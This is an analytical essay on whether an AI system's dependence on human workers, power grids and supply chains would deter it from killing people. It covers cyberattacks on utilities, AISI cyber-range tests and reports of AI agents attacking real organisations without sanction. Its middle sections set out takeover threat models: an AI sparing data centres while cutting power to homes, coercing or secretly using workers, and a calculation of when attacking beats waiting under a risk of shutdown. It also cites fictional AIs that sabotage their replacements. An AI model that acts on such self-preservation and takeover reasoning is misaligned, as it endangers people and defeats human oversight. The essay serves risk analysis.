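A simple formula shows how much the loop between gas and electricity can matter. Suppose that losing 1% of electricity reduces gas deliveries by *a*%, and losing 1% of gas reduces electricity by *b*%. Each round of losses causes another, so an initial loss *L* grows to

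*L* / (1 − *ab*).

Gas supplies roughly 40% of American electricity, so we can set *b* at 0.4. If *a* is 0.5, an initial loss of 10% becomes 12.5%. If *ab* were 0.8, the same loss would grow to 50%, and at 1 it would keep growing until everything was off. In small outages *a* is probably low, because many pipeline compressors burn gas from the pipeline itself and grid operators can give gas facilities priority. But *a* would rise once an outage outlasted the backup power at those facilities.

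Waterworks need electricity to pump and treat water, while most large power stations need water for steam and cooling. Phone masts often have only a few hours of backup battery power, and the crews who restart a grid need working communications to coordinate. Data centres need all three services, and some utilities now depend on data centres to run their software, as do hospitals and banks.

### What real attacks have done

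The best-documented cyberattacks on electricity and heat supplies have had small effects, and most of them were brief.

| Attack | Who lost service | Time to recovery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Western Ukraine, December 2015 | About 225,000 electricity customers | Up to 6 hours |
| Kyiv, December 2016 | Part of the city | About 1 hour |
| Lviv, Ukraine, January 2024 | About 600 apartment buildings, which lost heating | Almost 2 days |
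| Poland, December 2025 | Nobody | One small plant had a short outage |
| Britain, July 2026 | Nobody | One small plant was offline for 4 days |

The Polish attacks were the most ambitious. *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by the country's computer emergency team, CERT Polska, describes coordinated attacks on more than 30 wind and solar farms and on a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers. The attacks came during snow and low temperatures, and CERT Polska compares them to arson. The farms lost contact with the grid operator but kept generating, and the plant kept supplying heat. In August, its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) disclosed an attack on a second, smaller plant. A turbine there stopped briefly, but the operators reacted quickly and the 50,000 residents it serves didn't lose their heating.

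*Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) describes the British case. The plant was so small that a government source called it "less than a rounding error" compared with the grid's capacity, according to Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days in unprecedented cyberattack*. The link to Iran comes from a report in The Telegraph, and the attackers' purpose is unclear.

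Attacks on American water and wastewater systems in the same month affected more people. Ynetnews reports incidents in 12 states, with flooding or low water pressure in some places and advice to boil drinking water in others. *Iranian hackers shut down UK power plant for days* (World Israel News, 2026) reports that attackers targeted more than 30 municipal systems in Minnesota alone, and that some utilities had to switch to manual control.

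Many other attacks on utilities do not affect the supply. In October 2026, hackers obtained the contact details of roughly 300,000 customers through an American power company's online portal, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia Power data breach hits 300,000 customers* (2026). DysruptionHub's *Network intrusion disrupts Sangre de Cristo Electric Association services in Colorado* (2026) describes an intrusion that disrupted a small electric company's billing and telephones.

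Some outages that look like attacks have ordinary causes. Skinner (2026) reports in *What a doomsday cyberattack could look like* that officials found no evidence that anyone had coordinated a run of failures at American banks, airports and technology companies in November 2026. When parts of Israel lost power for 20 minutes later that month, the electricity company blamed a short circuit (Cedar News, *Power Restored in Israel After Short Circuit Triggers 20-Minute Outages*, 2026).

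Missiles have done far more harm to power grids than hackers have. UA.News' *In the Mykolaiv region, nearly 24,000 customers are still without power* reports that one night of Russian strikes in October 2026 damaged 26 Ukrainian power facilities and left at least 600,000 consumers without electricity. *Russian hackers target Kyiv electric utility website amid widespread power outages* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that hackers took down the website of Kyiv's electricity distributor in December, but that the strikes caused the city's blackouts.

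### Why the effects were short and local

Most of these attacks left the heavy equipment usable, and people nearby could work it by hand. In 2015, Ukrainian crews drove to the substations and restored the supply manually within hours, although repairing the control systems took months. If an attack also killed or scattered the crews, the same interference with computers could cause a much longer blackout. Repairing physical damage takes even more labour. The Kyiv Independent's *Kyiv electricity operator's website hacked amid widespread power outage* quotes a Ukrainian power plant manager who said that people sometimes worked 24-hour shifts with no days off.

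Engineers also build large grids with spare capacity. Europe's transmission network follows the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after the loss of any single line, transformer or generating unit. The Insider's *Germany investigates second suspected electricity grid sabotage case* reports that suspected sabotage knocked out five generating units totalling 4.2 gigawatts on 1 September 2026, but no customers lost power. The owner expected to restore more than half of that capacity the next day. Herbert Saurugg, an Austrian blackout expert, told The Insider that a large blackout would require several simultaneous failures in different regions, though he warned that an unexpected fault at the wrong moment could still start a cascade.

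Johns Hopkins APL (2025), an American research laboratory, argues that solar panels and batteries can make a grid more resilient because an attacker would have to disrupt many more sites. The Polish case weakens this argument a little, since the attackers reached more than 30 sites in one day. But the sites kept generating electricity.

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, estimates that a catastrophic attack, one causing $100 billion in damage, would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week. GovAI considers that roughly 10,000 times larger than any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

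The Ukrainian figures lead to a similar result. If 225,000 customers lost power for six hours, and each customer represents 2.5 people, the 2015 attack caused about 3.4 million person-hours of blackout. GovAI's scenario involves 16.8 billion person-hours, about 5,000 times as many. The true ratio is higher because many Ukrainian customers got their power back sooner.

GovAI found no single technical obstacle to an attack on that scale. The main difficulty seems to be organising many different skills against dozens or hundreds of sites. The most capable states may already be able to do this, but the prospect of retaliation discourages them from doing it outside a war. GovAI also expects that an AI system that could enable less skilled attackers to do it would probably create worse dangers in other fields. An attack that did $10 billion in damage looks considerably easier.

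If organisation is the main limit on these attacks, AI could weaken that limit. A human team needs years to recruit and train specialists, whereas an AI system can run hundreds of copies of itself, each with the same skills. So it matters how well AI systems can already attack a network on their own.

### What AI systems can do now

In July 2025, about fifty experts at a meeting in Washington broadly agreed that attackers' use of AI had so far been "incremental, not transformative", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026). AI models have improved a great deal since then.

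The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, uses simulated networks called cyber ranges to see whether a model can carry out a whole attack. The range most relevant to power and water is Cooling Tower. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, a computer system that runs physical machinery. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete it, though AISI cautioned that this didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking such systems.

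A newer version of the same model completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be from about 7% to 65%. The model also completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts. The simulated networks are small and undefended, and the model starts with access to them. A real control room has operators who might notice a problem and take over by hand.

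AISI then built a harder range, called Zero Energy. Despite the name, it simulates a company's office network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on 1 December, covers two OpenAI models that did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. A typical successful run by the newest model took about 15 hours and cost $168.

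A setup error had given the models more access than AISI intended, and AISI had switched off their safeguards against cyberattacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the results did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation, or show that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought many real company networks may be less secure than the simulated one, which makes the result more worrying.

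AI agents also broke into real systems in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR later found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. Anthropic disclosed the same month that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. Mobile Europe's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents attempt cyber attacks in UK test* reports that AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its own research systems on 28 July. AISI found that agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations".

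Nobody had told these agents to attack outsiders. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes a later, fully simulated test of the same tendency. With its protective filters off, GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

None of these tests or incidents showed an AI system causing physical damage or deaths. The Hugging Face attack is evidence that hundreds of agents can work together, which is directly relevant to the limit GovAI identified. But the agents attacked a single company that runs on software. An attack on a national grid would have to disrupt many separate utilities with different equipment, and keep disrupting them while their staff tried to restore power.

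### How many people a long blackout would kill

Many scenarios describe attacks on this scale. *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, from the American think tank CSIS, opens with a fictional 2030 in which power, phones and banks fail together. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise about a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. These scenarios assume that the attack succeeds, so they can't be used to estimate how likely it is.

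In 2015, the insurance market Lloyd's of London and researchers at Cambridge described a hypothetical cyberattack that cuts power to 93 million people in the north-eastern United States. They put the cost at up to a trillion dollars, according to Insurance Journal. They expected deaths to rise as health and safety systems failed. Fortune (2015) reports that Lloyd's estimated such an event would happen about once every 200 years.

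Real blackouts are a better guide to how many people would die. The 2003 blackout lasted about a day in New York City and caused about 90 extra deaths among the city's 8 million people. Texas counted 246 deaths from the 2021 storm and its outages, many from cold. People who rely on medical equipment at home are in danger within hours. Unsafe water and shortages of medicine and food matter more the longer an outage lasts.

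The best modern evidence on a long blackout comes from Puerto Rico, where Hurricane Maria destroyed much of the grid in September 2017. The last customers waited almost a year to get power back. Researchers commissioned by the island's government estimated 2,975 extra deaths over the first six months, about 0.09% of the population. The same rate across the United States would mean roughly 300,000 deaths.

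Extrapolating from Puerto Rico could overstate or understate the deaths from a nationwide blackout. The hurricane itself caused some of the island's deaths, and a blackout alone would not flatten houses or block roads. But the island also received fuel, generators, food and repair crews from the mainland, and many people left. If the whole United States lost power, there would be much less outside help for each person who needed it.

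Some advocates of stronger grid protection go much further and say that a year without electricity could kill up to 90% of Americans. The figure goes back at least to a congressional hearing in July 2008. Representative Roscoe Bartlett described *One Second After*, a novel not yet in print, in which most Americans die in the year after an EMP attack. He asked William Graham, chairman of the EMP Commission, whether that was realistic. Graham said it was in the correct range, because a basically rural economy could support only about 30 million people, a tenth of the country's population. He repeated the 90% figure to Congress in written testimony in 2017.

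Thirty million is close to the American population in 1860, so the figure is effectively an estimate of how many people the land could feed with old methods. It doesn't predict how many would die in a particular blackout, which would depend on how much power returned each month, how much food was in storage, and how much help came from abroad. The United States grows far more grain than its people eat, and even a little electricity and diesel would move a lot of it. But modern Americans lack the farm animals, tools and skills of 1860, so without power, fuel, stored food or foreign help, the country might not feed even 30 million people in the first year.

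A complete national blackout lasting a year could plausibly kill millions of people. The 90% figure also requires almost no recovery and almost no outside help, and neither Graham's reasoning nor any past blackout gives good reason to expect both. No cyberattack has caused a blackout anywhere near that long.

### Could an attack spare the data centres?

Power companies can choose who keeps electricity in a shortage. After explosives damaged a Colombian power line in November 2026, the department of Caquetá had electricity in three-hour blocks, while hospitals, water plants and prisons had a continuous supply, according to The Rio Times' *Colombia Blames Attack for Southern Blackout* (2026). An AI system that controlled a grid's switches could in principle keep data centres running while cutting power to homes.

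People would probably reverse that choice quickly. A large data centre uses as much electricity as a city, and staff at a power station or substation could disconnect it by hand. In 2025, Texas passed a law requiring large new electricity users, including data centres, to be able to cut their demand when the grid runs short.

It would also be hard to cut off people's water or communications without affecting the machines. Many data centres use mains water to cool their chips, and their staff need it for drinking. An AI system that cut off a country's communications would lose contact with its own copies there and with any people or machines it was directing.

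The length of the attack matters most. In a regional blackout of a few days, a data centre could run on its generators, and copies of the AI system elsewhere would be unaffected. But past blackouts of that length have killed hundreds of people at most. A blackout would probably have to last for months to kill a large part of a population, but a data centre would use up its stored fuel within weeks, even with most of its racks switched off.

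The AI system would need power station operators, gas engineers and tanker drivers to keep the data centres running for months while their own families had no electricity or clean water. It could offer to supply their towns, but each town it spared would reduce the death toll and give people a base from which to restore the rest of the grid. A data centre with its own solar farm and batteries might not need these workers until its equipment failed.

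## Whether dependence on people would hold a machine back

An AI system that planned to run for centuries would need its equipment repaired or replaced, and an attack might kill the people who could do that. As long as machines need people, this might give an AI a reason not to kill them. How strong a reason depends on the system's goals, its beliefs, and what it expects to happen if it does nothing.

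### The suicide argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and is one of the best-known advocates of the view that advanced AI will kill everyone. In 2022 he wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead "within the same second". A post on the AI Impacts blog replies that both sides can lose a conflict. It argues that if everyone died suddenly in a society like today's, the AI would not survive either, because nobody would run the grid or make new chips.

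One objection is that the AI could work out the missing skills after the attack. AI Impacts accepts that it might, but argues that the AI couldn't be confident of skills it had never tested and would be risking its whole future on them. Better robots would reduce the risk but not remove it, because the AI would still lack the workers' tacit knowledge. The risk also depends on how many skills the AI needs. If it had to take over 20 essential industries, with an independent 90% chance of managing each in time, its chance of managing all 20 would be 0.9^20, or about 12%. With a 99% chance for each, it would be about 82%.

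The AI could improve those odds by practising first. AI Impacts replies that practice would be much easier to detect than lies about its goals. An AI might hide its intentions in calculations that nobody understands, but it would need a power grid to practise running one. People could also ask an AI to prove that it can reproduce itself, for example by designing self-replicating space probes, but AI Impacts considers this an obviously dangerous request.

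The AI could also force or persuade skilled people to work for it until it has learned their jobs. AI Impacts thinks this would be hard, because the AI would need the cooperation of all the relevant workers around the world, not just a small group it had picked. Large numbers also make secrecy difficult. If each person who knew the plan had a 1% chance of exposing it, ten people would keep the secret 90% of the time, 100 people 37% of the time, and 1,000 people almost never. But most workers wouldn't need to know the plan. Power station operators already keep AI systems running for wages, and they would have no reason to stop before an attack began.

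Finally, the AI might not care whether it survives. AI Impacts answers that people who expect an AI to kill everyone usually think it would do so to gain power for its long-term goals. It argues that an AI with such goals would need to survive, and one without them would have less reason to seize the world's resources. That seems right for attacks meant to gain power. But some people kill others and then themselves, and AI Impacts accepts that an AI could do something similar.

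A reader commented that the post overstates the obstacles because it never considers how an AI would try to solve them, and so misses obvious partial solutions. The reader agreed that such an AI would need people for at least some time, and thought the interesting question was how long.

The AI wouldn't need every industry at once, which makes its problem much easier. If it could keep the power on, it could run for years on existing chips, including ones people no longer used, while it learned to make new ones. If only three of the 20 industries had to work immediately, and it had a 90% chance of success with each, its chance of getting through the first weeks would be 73%. It could make repeated attempts at the rest. But electricity is the most urgent need, and an unattended grid would probably fail within about a day. The AI would need many capable robots already in place at power stations,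 and nobody has built them yet.

### Industry first, extinction later

Yudkowsky doesn't expect an AI to kill everyone while it still needs them. In the *Transcript* of a question-and-answer session for the podcast Bankless, a listener objects that an AI has no hands. Yudkowsky replies that it would probably start by getting people to do things for it, because that would be quickest. But people are slow, so it would have them help build tiny, fast factories, after which it would no longer need people. He thinks the AI could invent this technology itself without the outside world knowing.

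Ajeya Cotra also argues, in Planned Obsolescence, that AI systems would have to become self-sufficient before killing the last person, or they would cause their own collapse. They could move toward self-sufficiency by manipulating or coercing people into providing infrastructure, perhaps in secret. Her argument leaves open how many people might die before then.

AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings. People die in the one where AI companies keep racing each other, and nearly all the killing comes at the end of the story. By mid-2028, a superintelligent system called Agent-5 controls its developer's computers and advises the American government. The United States and China, each afraid of the other, set up special zones for new factories. Agent-5 directs the construction workers through smartphones and augmented-reality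 glasses, and by the end of the year the factories are making a million robots a month.

In the AI 2027 scenario, most people have no useful work to do by late 2029. A successor to the American and Chinese systems is now in charge, and it waits "unusually long" before turning on people, to be sure of success. In mid-2030, when people are getting in the way of its expansion, it kills almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. In the site's short version of the scenario, the attack comes once the AI has enough robots.

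The numbers are consistent with that order. If output started at a million robots a month at the end of 2028 and doubled every year, the factories would make another 32 million by mid-2030. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people. But a million a month is more than a thousand times the output of an industry that makes 10,000 humanoid robots a year, so production would have to grow extraordinarily fast for the scenario to happen.

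Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez that people would have strong reasons to build such an economy, because whoever built one first would gain enormous economic and military advantages. Existing robots could do the work under the control of superintelligent systems.

In Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, much of the killing comes earlier. According to SuperSummary's study guide, the book's story follows an AI called Sable that steals a copy of itself from its developer. Sable promotes robotics research but fears rival AI systems that it can't sabotage, so it looks for a way to weaken human control without losing the technology it depends on.

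Sable causes a pandemic in which each patient needs an individually designed treatment. Because copies of Sable design the treatments, it can choose whom to save. People devote every GPU in the world to running those copies. Six months after the outbreak, a tenth of humanity has died, and the shortage of workers has ended resistance to automation. As more workers die, factories later produce humanoid robots to replace them. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable becomes superintelligent and builds molecular machines that make ordinary industry obsolete. Sable then kills the last people, either deliberately or by making the planet uninhabitable through its construction.

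Most power grids might keep running if a tenth of the workforce died, so that part of the story is plausible. Replacing the dead workers is harder. If AI systems need 30 million people, losing a tenth means replacing 3 million. The factories in AI 2027 could make that many robots in three months, but an industry that made 10,000 a year would need 300 years. Sable's plan works only if a large robot industry already exists or grows very quickly during a pandemic.

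In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe the story as an illustration of how their arguments fit together, not a claim that events will happen this way. They think almost every path leads to the same ending, so they can predict the ending without predicting the path. In one of their alternatives, there is no early attack. AI systems gradually spread through the economy until they could cut people out of the loop if they worked together.

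The suicide argument is therefore a good objection to a sudden attack today, but it doesn't rule out these sequences, where dependence on people delays extinction without preventing it. The agreement among these writers is only weak evidence that they are right, since they know each other's work and all assume an AI that can outwit people for months or years.

### When dependence deters

Dependence on people can deter an AI from attacking them only if the AI values the long run, knows that it depends on them, and expects to keep running if it does nothing.

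An AI that wants only to finish today's task loses nothing if the grid fails next week. It can also be hard to tell whether a system values the long run. In AI 2027, individual copies of an AI called Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, because that happens constantly in their work, but the collective they belong to tries to preserve itself. Testing how one copy reacts to shutdown might therefore reveal little about what thousands of them would do together.

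For dependence to deter an AI, the AI must also know that it needs people. Yudkowsky attributes the absence of nuclear war partly to everybody knowing what would happen if one began. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what AI systems need. A system that knew a great deal about software but little about pipelines could easily underestimate how much work people do.

The AI's expectations about its own future may matter most. Suppose it has a 5% chance of surviving for the long term if it attacks everyone, and a 60% chance if it doesn't. Not attacking makes it 12 times as likely to survive. Now suppose it learns that its developer plans to shut it down, so its chance of surviving without an attack falls to 2%. Attacking then makes it two and a half times as likely to survive, even though it depends on people as much as before and probably still wouldn't survive.

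Survival may not be all it wants. If *a* is its chance of surviving after an attack and *w* its chance if it waits, and success would be worth *A* to it after an attack and *W* without one, it does better by attacking when

*aA* > *wW*.

If an AI had a 5% chance of success after an attack and a 60% chance without one, attacking would make sense only if success after an attack were worth more than 12 times as much as success without one. An AI that only wanted to keep running would have no reason to attack, but one that wanted to fill the galaxy with its own projects, and expected people to stop it, might think the risk worthwhile.

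But waiting can also give an AI time to become less dependent. Suppose its chance of surviving an attack starts at 5% and rises by five percentage points a year as automation spreads. Suppose also that people have a fixed chance *s* of shutting it down each year. If it plans to attack after *t* years, its overall chance of surviving is

0.05 × (1 + *t*) × (1 − *s*)^*t*.

| Yearly chance of shutdown | Best time to attack | Overall chance of surviving |
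| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | After 8 or 9 years | 19% |
| 20% | After 3 or 4 years | 10% |
| 30% | After 2 years | 7% |
| 50% | Now or after 1 year | 5% |

These figures are invented, and the model assumes that an AI that never attacks will eventually be shut down. A real system might be able to reach an agreement with people instead. But the model explains why AI 2027's system can wait for years while Sable can't. A more secure AI has less reason to hurry, which gives people more time to discover its plans and gives the AI more time to prepare.

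A rival AI can create the same pressure as a threat of shutdown. Fear of competitors drives Sable to act early. In AI 2027, Agent-4 sabotages research that would lead to its replacement, and the American and Chinese systems later make a deal because neither wants to fight the other.

These calculations all concern an attack on everyone. An attack that killed one person in a hundred would leave nearly all the AI's human maintainers at work, so the AI's need for them would hardly deter it. The risk that survivors would find out and switch it off might still do so.

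### Control without extinction

An AI that needs workers could take control of them instead of killing them. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and keep control of it while still relying on people for important physical tasks.

AI 2027 describes how an AI's dependence on people could keep them alive for years after they lose control. In its scenario, December 2027 is probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future, and the killing comes two and a half years later. During much of that time, people are richer and healthier than ever, and many still work for the AI.

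The workers would have some power, since they could refuse to run the power stations. But they would have to realise that the AI was in control, agree to act together, and refuse before robots could replace them. If the AI paid good wages and gave sensible instructions, there might never be an obvious moment to refuse.

Whether people would survive once the AI no longer needed them is a separate question. In the Bankless session, Yudkowsky compares people to cows, which we keep partly because they turn grass into meat better than anything human engineers can yet build. He expects a superintelligent AI to design replacements for anything people can do, so it would have no such reason to keep them. It would spare people if it cared about them even slightly, but he thinks giving an AI a little concern for people is as hard as giving it complete concern.

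In a discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, one commenter puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, rather than 99%. The commenter guesses that killing everyone would increase the AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion, so even a very weak preference for keeping people alive might be enough for the AI to spare them. But the commenter also warns that an AI that developed industry as fast as possible could wreck the human habitat and kill many people as a side effect. Nobody has good evidence for these numbers, but such a preference might keep people alive even if the AI didn't need them as workers.

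### When a person chooses the attack

The suicide argument offers no protection against misuse, because the attacker may not care about the AI system's survival, or even their own.

Human attackers also depend on the society they attack, often more than a computer does. If Aum Shinrikyo had killed everyone else, its members would have had to find food, medicine and electricity without the rest of Japan, but the cult tried to make weapons anyway. This is only one case, but it shows that a group can plan to survive and still ignore what its survival requires.

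An AI system might in principle refuse to help start an epidemic because the epidemic would endanger its hardware. It would have to care about its long-term survival, understand what it needs to survive, and recognise what the user was trying to do. Developers would be unwise to train a model to care about its survival for this purpose, because that could also give it a reason to resist being shut down.

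### Would anyone notice?

If an AI must build its own industry before it can safely kill everyone, people may get a warning. *There may be powerful AI safety levers in the energy sector* points out that a very large AI site is harder to move than software. It needs land, cooling, transformers, a grid connection and often several kinds of official permission. Satellite images in Sloan's *Energy suck* (2025) plainly show about five weeks of construction at the Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas. Mines, chip factories and power stations would be at least as hard to hide.

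But people may not be alarmed by what they see. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, jokes about investors competing to build thousands of automated factories that a superintelligence could use, in his Astral Codex Ten review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In AI 2027, people watch the robot economy grow and approve new zones for it because it makes them rich. A smaller project could also escape notice. Sable keeps some of its robots in a remote barn, and Yudkowsky's tiny factories would need far less space than a chip plant.

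The number of people that AI systems still need, which Cotra and Lee discussed, would therefore be a better warning sign than a count of robots or data centres. It would also be worth recording how long power stations and data centres can run with nobody on site, and whether robots can repair one another using parts made by robots.

Progress on these measures would show how much of the deterrent was left, but not whether an AI was planning an attack, because it would usually come from companies trying to save money. Evidence of intent would have to come from the AI's own behaviour, such as acquiring power equipment or robots that nobody had asked for. Cotra suggests that even a present-day model trying to take over would attempt to become more self-sufficient, so developers could start watching for this now.

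Someone also has to act on the warning while people can still switch the machines off. In AI 2027, by the time everyone knows that the AI could overpower them, they have no practical way to stop it. Even so, each week without an attack makes them trust it more.

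## How fiction treats the problem

AI 2027 and the story of Sable belong to a long tradition of tales in which machines turn on the people who built them. The English writer Samuel Butler noticed the maintenance problem in 1863. In a newspaper article about machines one day ruling over people, he pointed out that they still relied entirely on people to reproduce. Many later writers ignored this problem, but the 1920 Czech play that gave us the word "robot" is about it. The play appeared in English as *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923).

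| Work | What kills people | What happens to the machines | Who maintains them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *R.U.R.* (1920) | A worldwide robot uprising | They keep working but wear out | Nobody knows how to make new ones |
| *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970) | A few nuclear missiles | The main computer is unharmed | People, under threat |
| *The Terminator* (1984) | Nuclear war, then robots | They fight on for decades | Automated factories |
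| *Reign of Steel* (1997) | Engineered diseases, then war | They take over the world | Automated factories and some human slaves |
| *The Matrix* (1999) | War between people and machines | They lose their solar power | Other machines |

### Robots that can't make robots

Čapek's robots are artificial workers of flesh and bone, made in an island factory. By the time they revolt, they do much of the world's work and serve in its armies. In a leaflet, the rebels order their fellow robots to kill every man and woman but to "save factories, railways, machinery, mines and raw materials". The attack succeeds, and industry carries on. A year later the robots have mined a billion tons of coal and have no room left for what they have made.

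But they can't make more robots. The best of them last about twenty years, and the machines meant to make new ones turn out only "shapeless clods". Eight million robots have died in the past year. If their ages were evenly spread, a twentieth of them would wear out each year, so there would have been about 160 million to begin with. That loss of 5% a year falls between the estimates of 3% and 9% for AI chips. The robots have almost solved the problem of closure, but they will die out because they can't make this one product.

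The massacre only partly explains why the robots can't make more robots. On the morning of the attack, Helena, the wife of the factory's general manager, burned both copies of the formula for making them because she wanted the factory to close. Dr Gall, the company's chief physiologist, couldn't write it out from memory and thought that recovering it by experiment might take years. The robots then killed him and spared Alquist, a builder, because he worked with his hands as they did, but he was no use in a laboratory.

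The managers had expected this dependence to protect them. They planned to escape by ship with the formula and dictate terms once the robots discovered they couldn't reproduce. But the robots believed they "could do everything", and they learned otherwise only after killing the people who might have helped. Their leader then offered Alquist the whole earth in exchange for the formula.

The ending of Čapek's play implies that two robots who have fallen in love will have children. This near miracle saves the robots from dying out, but AI chips cannot reproduce that way.

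### Ruling through people

In *Colossus: The Forbin Project*, the United States hands control of its nuclear missiles to Colossus, a supercomputer inside the Rocky Mountains. Colossus links up with its Soviet counterpart, and when the two governments cut the connection, each computer launches a missile at the other's country. One destroys an oil field and a nearby town. Later, Colossus detonates two more missiles to punish sabotage, killing thousands of people.

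Colossus has no robots, so it keeps nearly everyone alive and gives orders. People service its missiles and run its maintenance checks, and it plans a much larger computer complex on Crete. When programmers try to overload it, it has them executed and names their replacements. Cotra thinks roughly this arrangement is plausible, with an AI controlling the world while still relying on human labour.

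The film also shows why such an arrangement would be unstable, since anyone who services a machine has a chance to sabotage it. The programmers disguise their attack as an ordinary test, and the two governments begin secretly replacing the missiles' triggers with fakes. Both plans fail because Colossus is watching. An AI that relied on tens of millions of workers would have far more people to watch, most of them at sites much harder to monitor than a missile base.

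Colossus has its own nuclear reactor, which protects it from a failure of the public grid but not from losing its staff. Una estimates that an unattended nuclear plant would probably run for a few days to a week.

### Factories that run themselves

*The Terminator* doesn't address the problem. A military computer called Skynet decides that all people are a threat and starts a nuclear war, and the survivors then fight machines built in automated factories. The film doesn't explain who built those factories, what powered them in the first winter, or where they got their chips. Nuclear war is also a poor choice for Skynet, because it would wreck power grids and industry as well as kill people. The first sequel puts the immediate deaths at three billion, about half the world's population at the time. The machines would still have to fight the other half, with very little of the supply chain that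 a robot army would need.

In *The Matrix*, people do think about what the machines need. They darken the sky to cut off the machines' solar power. The machines respond by farming people and collecting heat and electricity from their bodies, which wouldn't work, because a body gives out only the energy that it takes in as food. Even with free food, the yield would be tiny. A resting person gives off about 100 watts of heat, and in a room at 20 degrees Celsius an ideal engine could turn about 5.5% of that into electricity. A single 100-kilowatt AI rack would need about 18,000 people. (A character mentions that the machines also have a form of fusion, in which case they could do without the people.)

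The backstory in *The Animatrix*, a 2003 collection of short films, deals with maintenance better. Before the war, the machines had founded an industrial nation and were exporting goods to the rest of the world, so they were probably close to self-sufficient when the fighting began. They survive a nuclear bombardment because radiation and heat harm them less than they harm people. That is reasonable for radiation, but blast and fire would still have destroyed their factories.

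The war machines in the 2017 game *Horizon Zero Dawn* copy themselves and need no crews or supply chain. They consume living things for fuel and building material until nothing on Earth is left alive. This is Cotra's idea of machines that grow, except that in the game the difficult engineering is already done.

### A revolt that begins with disease

*Reign of Steel*, David Pulver's setting for the role-playing game GURPS, comes closest to the scenarios that AI researchers now discuss. In 2031 a supercomputer at a biotechnology company in Manila becomes self-aware and concludes that humanity will destroy itself within 25 to 50 years. To survive, it secretly starts a revolt to bring the destruction forward and control how it happens.

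The computer awakens about a dozen others, and together they release engineered diseases. They also supply cures for some of the milder ones, which persuades people to give them more resources. As workers and soldiers become scarce, automated factories and weapons replace them. The machines don't start fighting openly until 2034, when about two-thirds of humanity is dead. About 40 million people are left when the war ends around 2037.

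In Yudkowsky and Soares's book, published 28 years later, Sable follows almost the same plan but kills only a tenth of humanity before robots replace the workers. Most power grids could probably cope with losing a tenth of their staff, but many would break up after losing two-thirds. Pulver puts the steps in a sensible order, but his timetable is hard to believe because the machines have about three years to automate the world's industry while most of the people who run it are dying.

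He also recognises that an AI can be partly self-sufficient. The AI that controls the Moon has too little industry to support itself, and most of the other AIs prefer to keep it that way. Several of the AIs on Earth still use human slaves after the war.

### Why the wars are long

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly went extinct, with no warning and no successor civilization. He thought this might be much more likely than heroes beating an army of robots, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch".

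A film needs characters who can affect what happens. They can shoot or outwit a robot soldier, and the audience can see who is winning. They can do much less about a disease that has already reached every country. A diesel shortage doesn't suit the plot either, because if the machines ran out of fuel after a week without deliveries, the war would end before the heroes could join it.

A long war therefore requires machines that can replace their losses for years without human help. The main dispute is whether machines could do this, but the writers have to assume they can before the story can start. Someone who has seen a dozen of these films may never have seen anyone ask how the machines became self-sufficient.

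### How stories affect judgement

If our sense of what is realistic comes partly from films and novels, we will overestimate the probability of futures that make good stories, because they feel familiar. Bostrom calls this error "good-story bias". He suggests correcting for it by giving more credence to boring scenarios and less to dramatic ones. The correction might raise the total probability we assign to catastrophe, since some boring disasters may seem far-fetched only because they haven't appeared in films.

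He offers this as a conditional argument and doesn't measure how strong the bias is, so it doesn't show how far to adjust an estimate. It's also harder to apply than it looks, because a robot war makes a good story, but so does a machine that kills its makers and then dies without them, as in Čapek's play. People may find the suicide argument convincing partly because they enjoy its irony.

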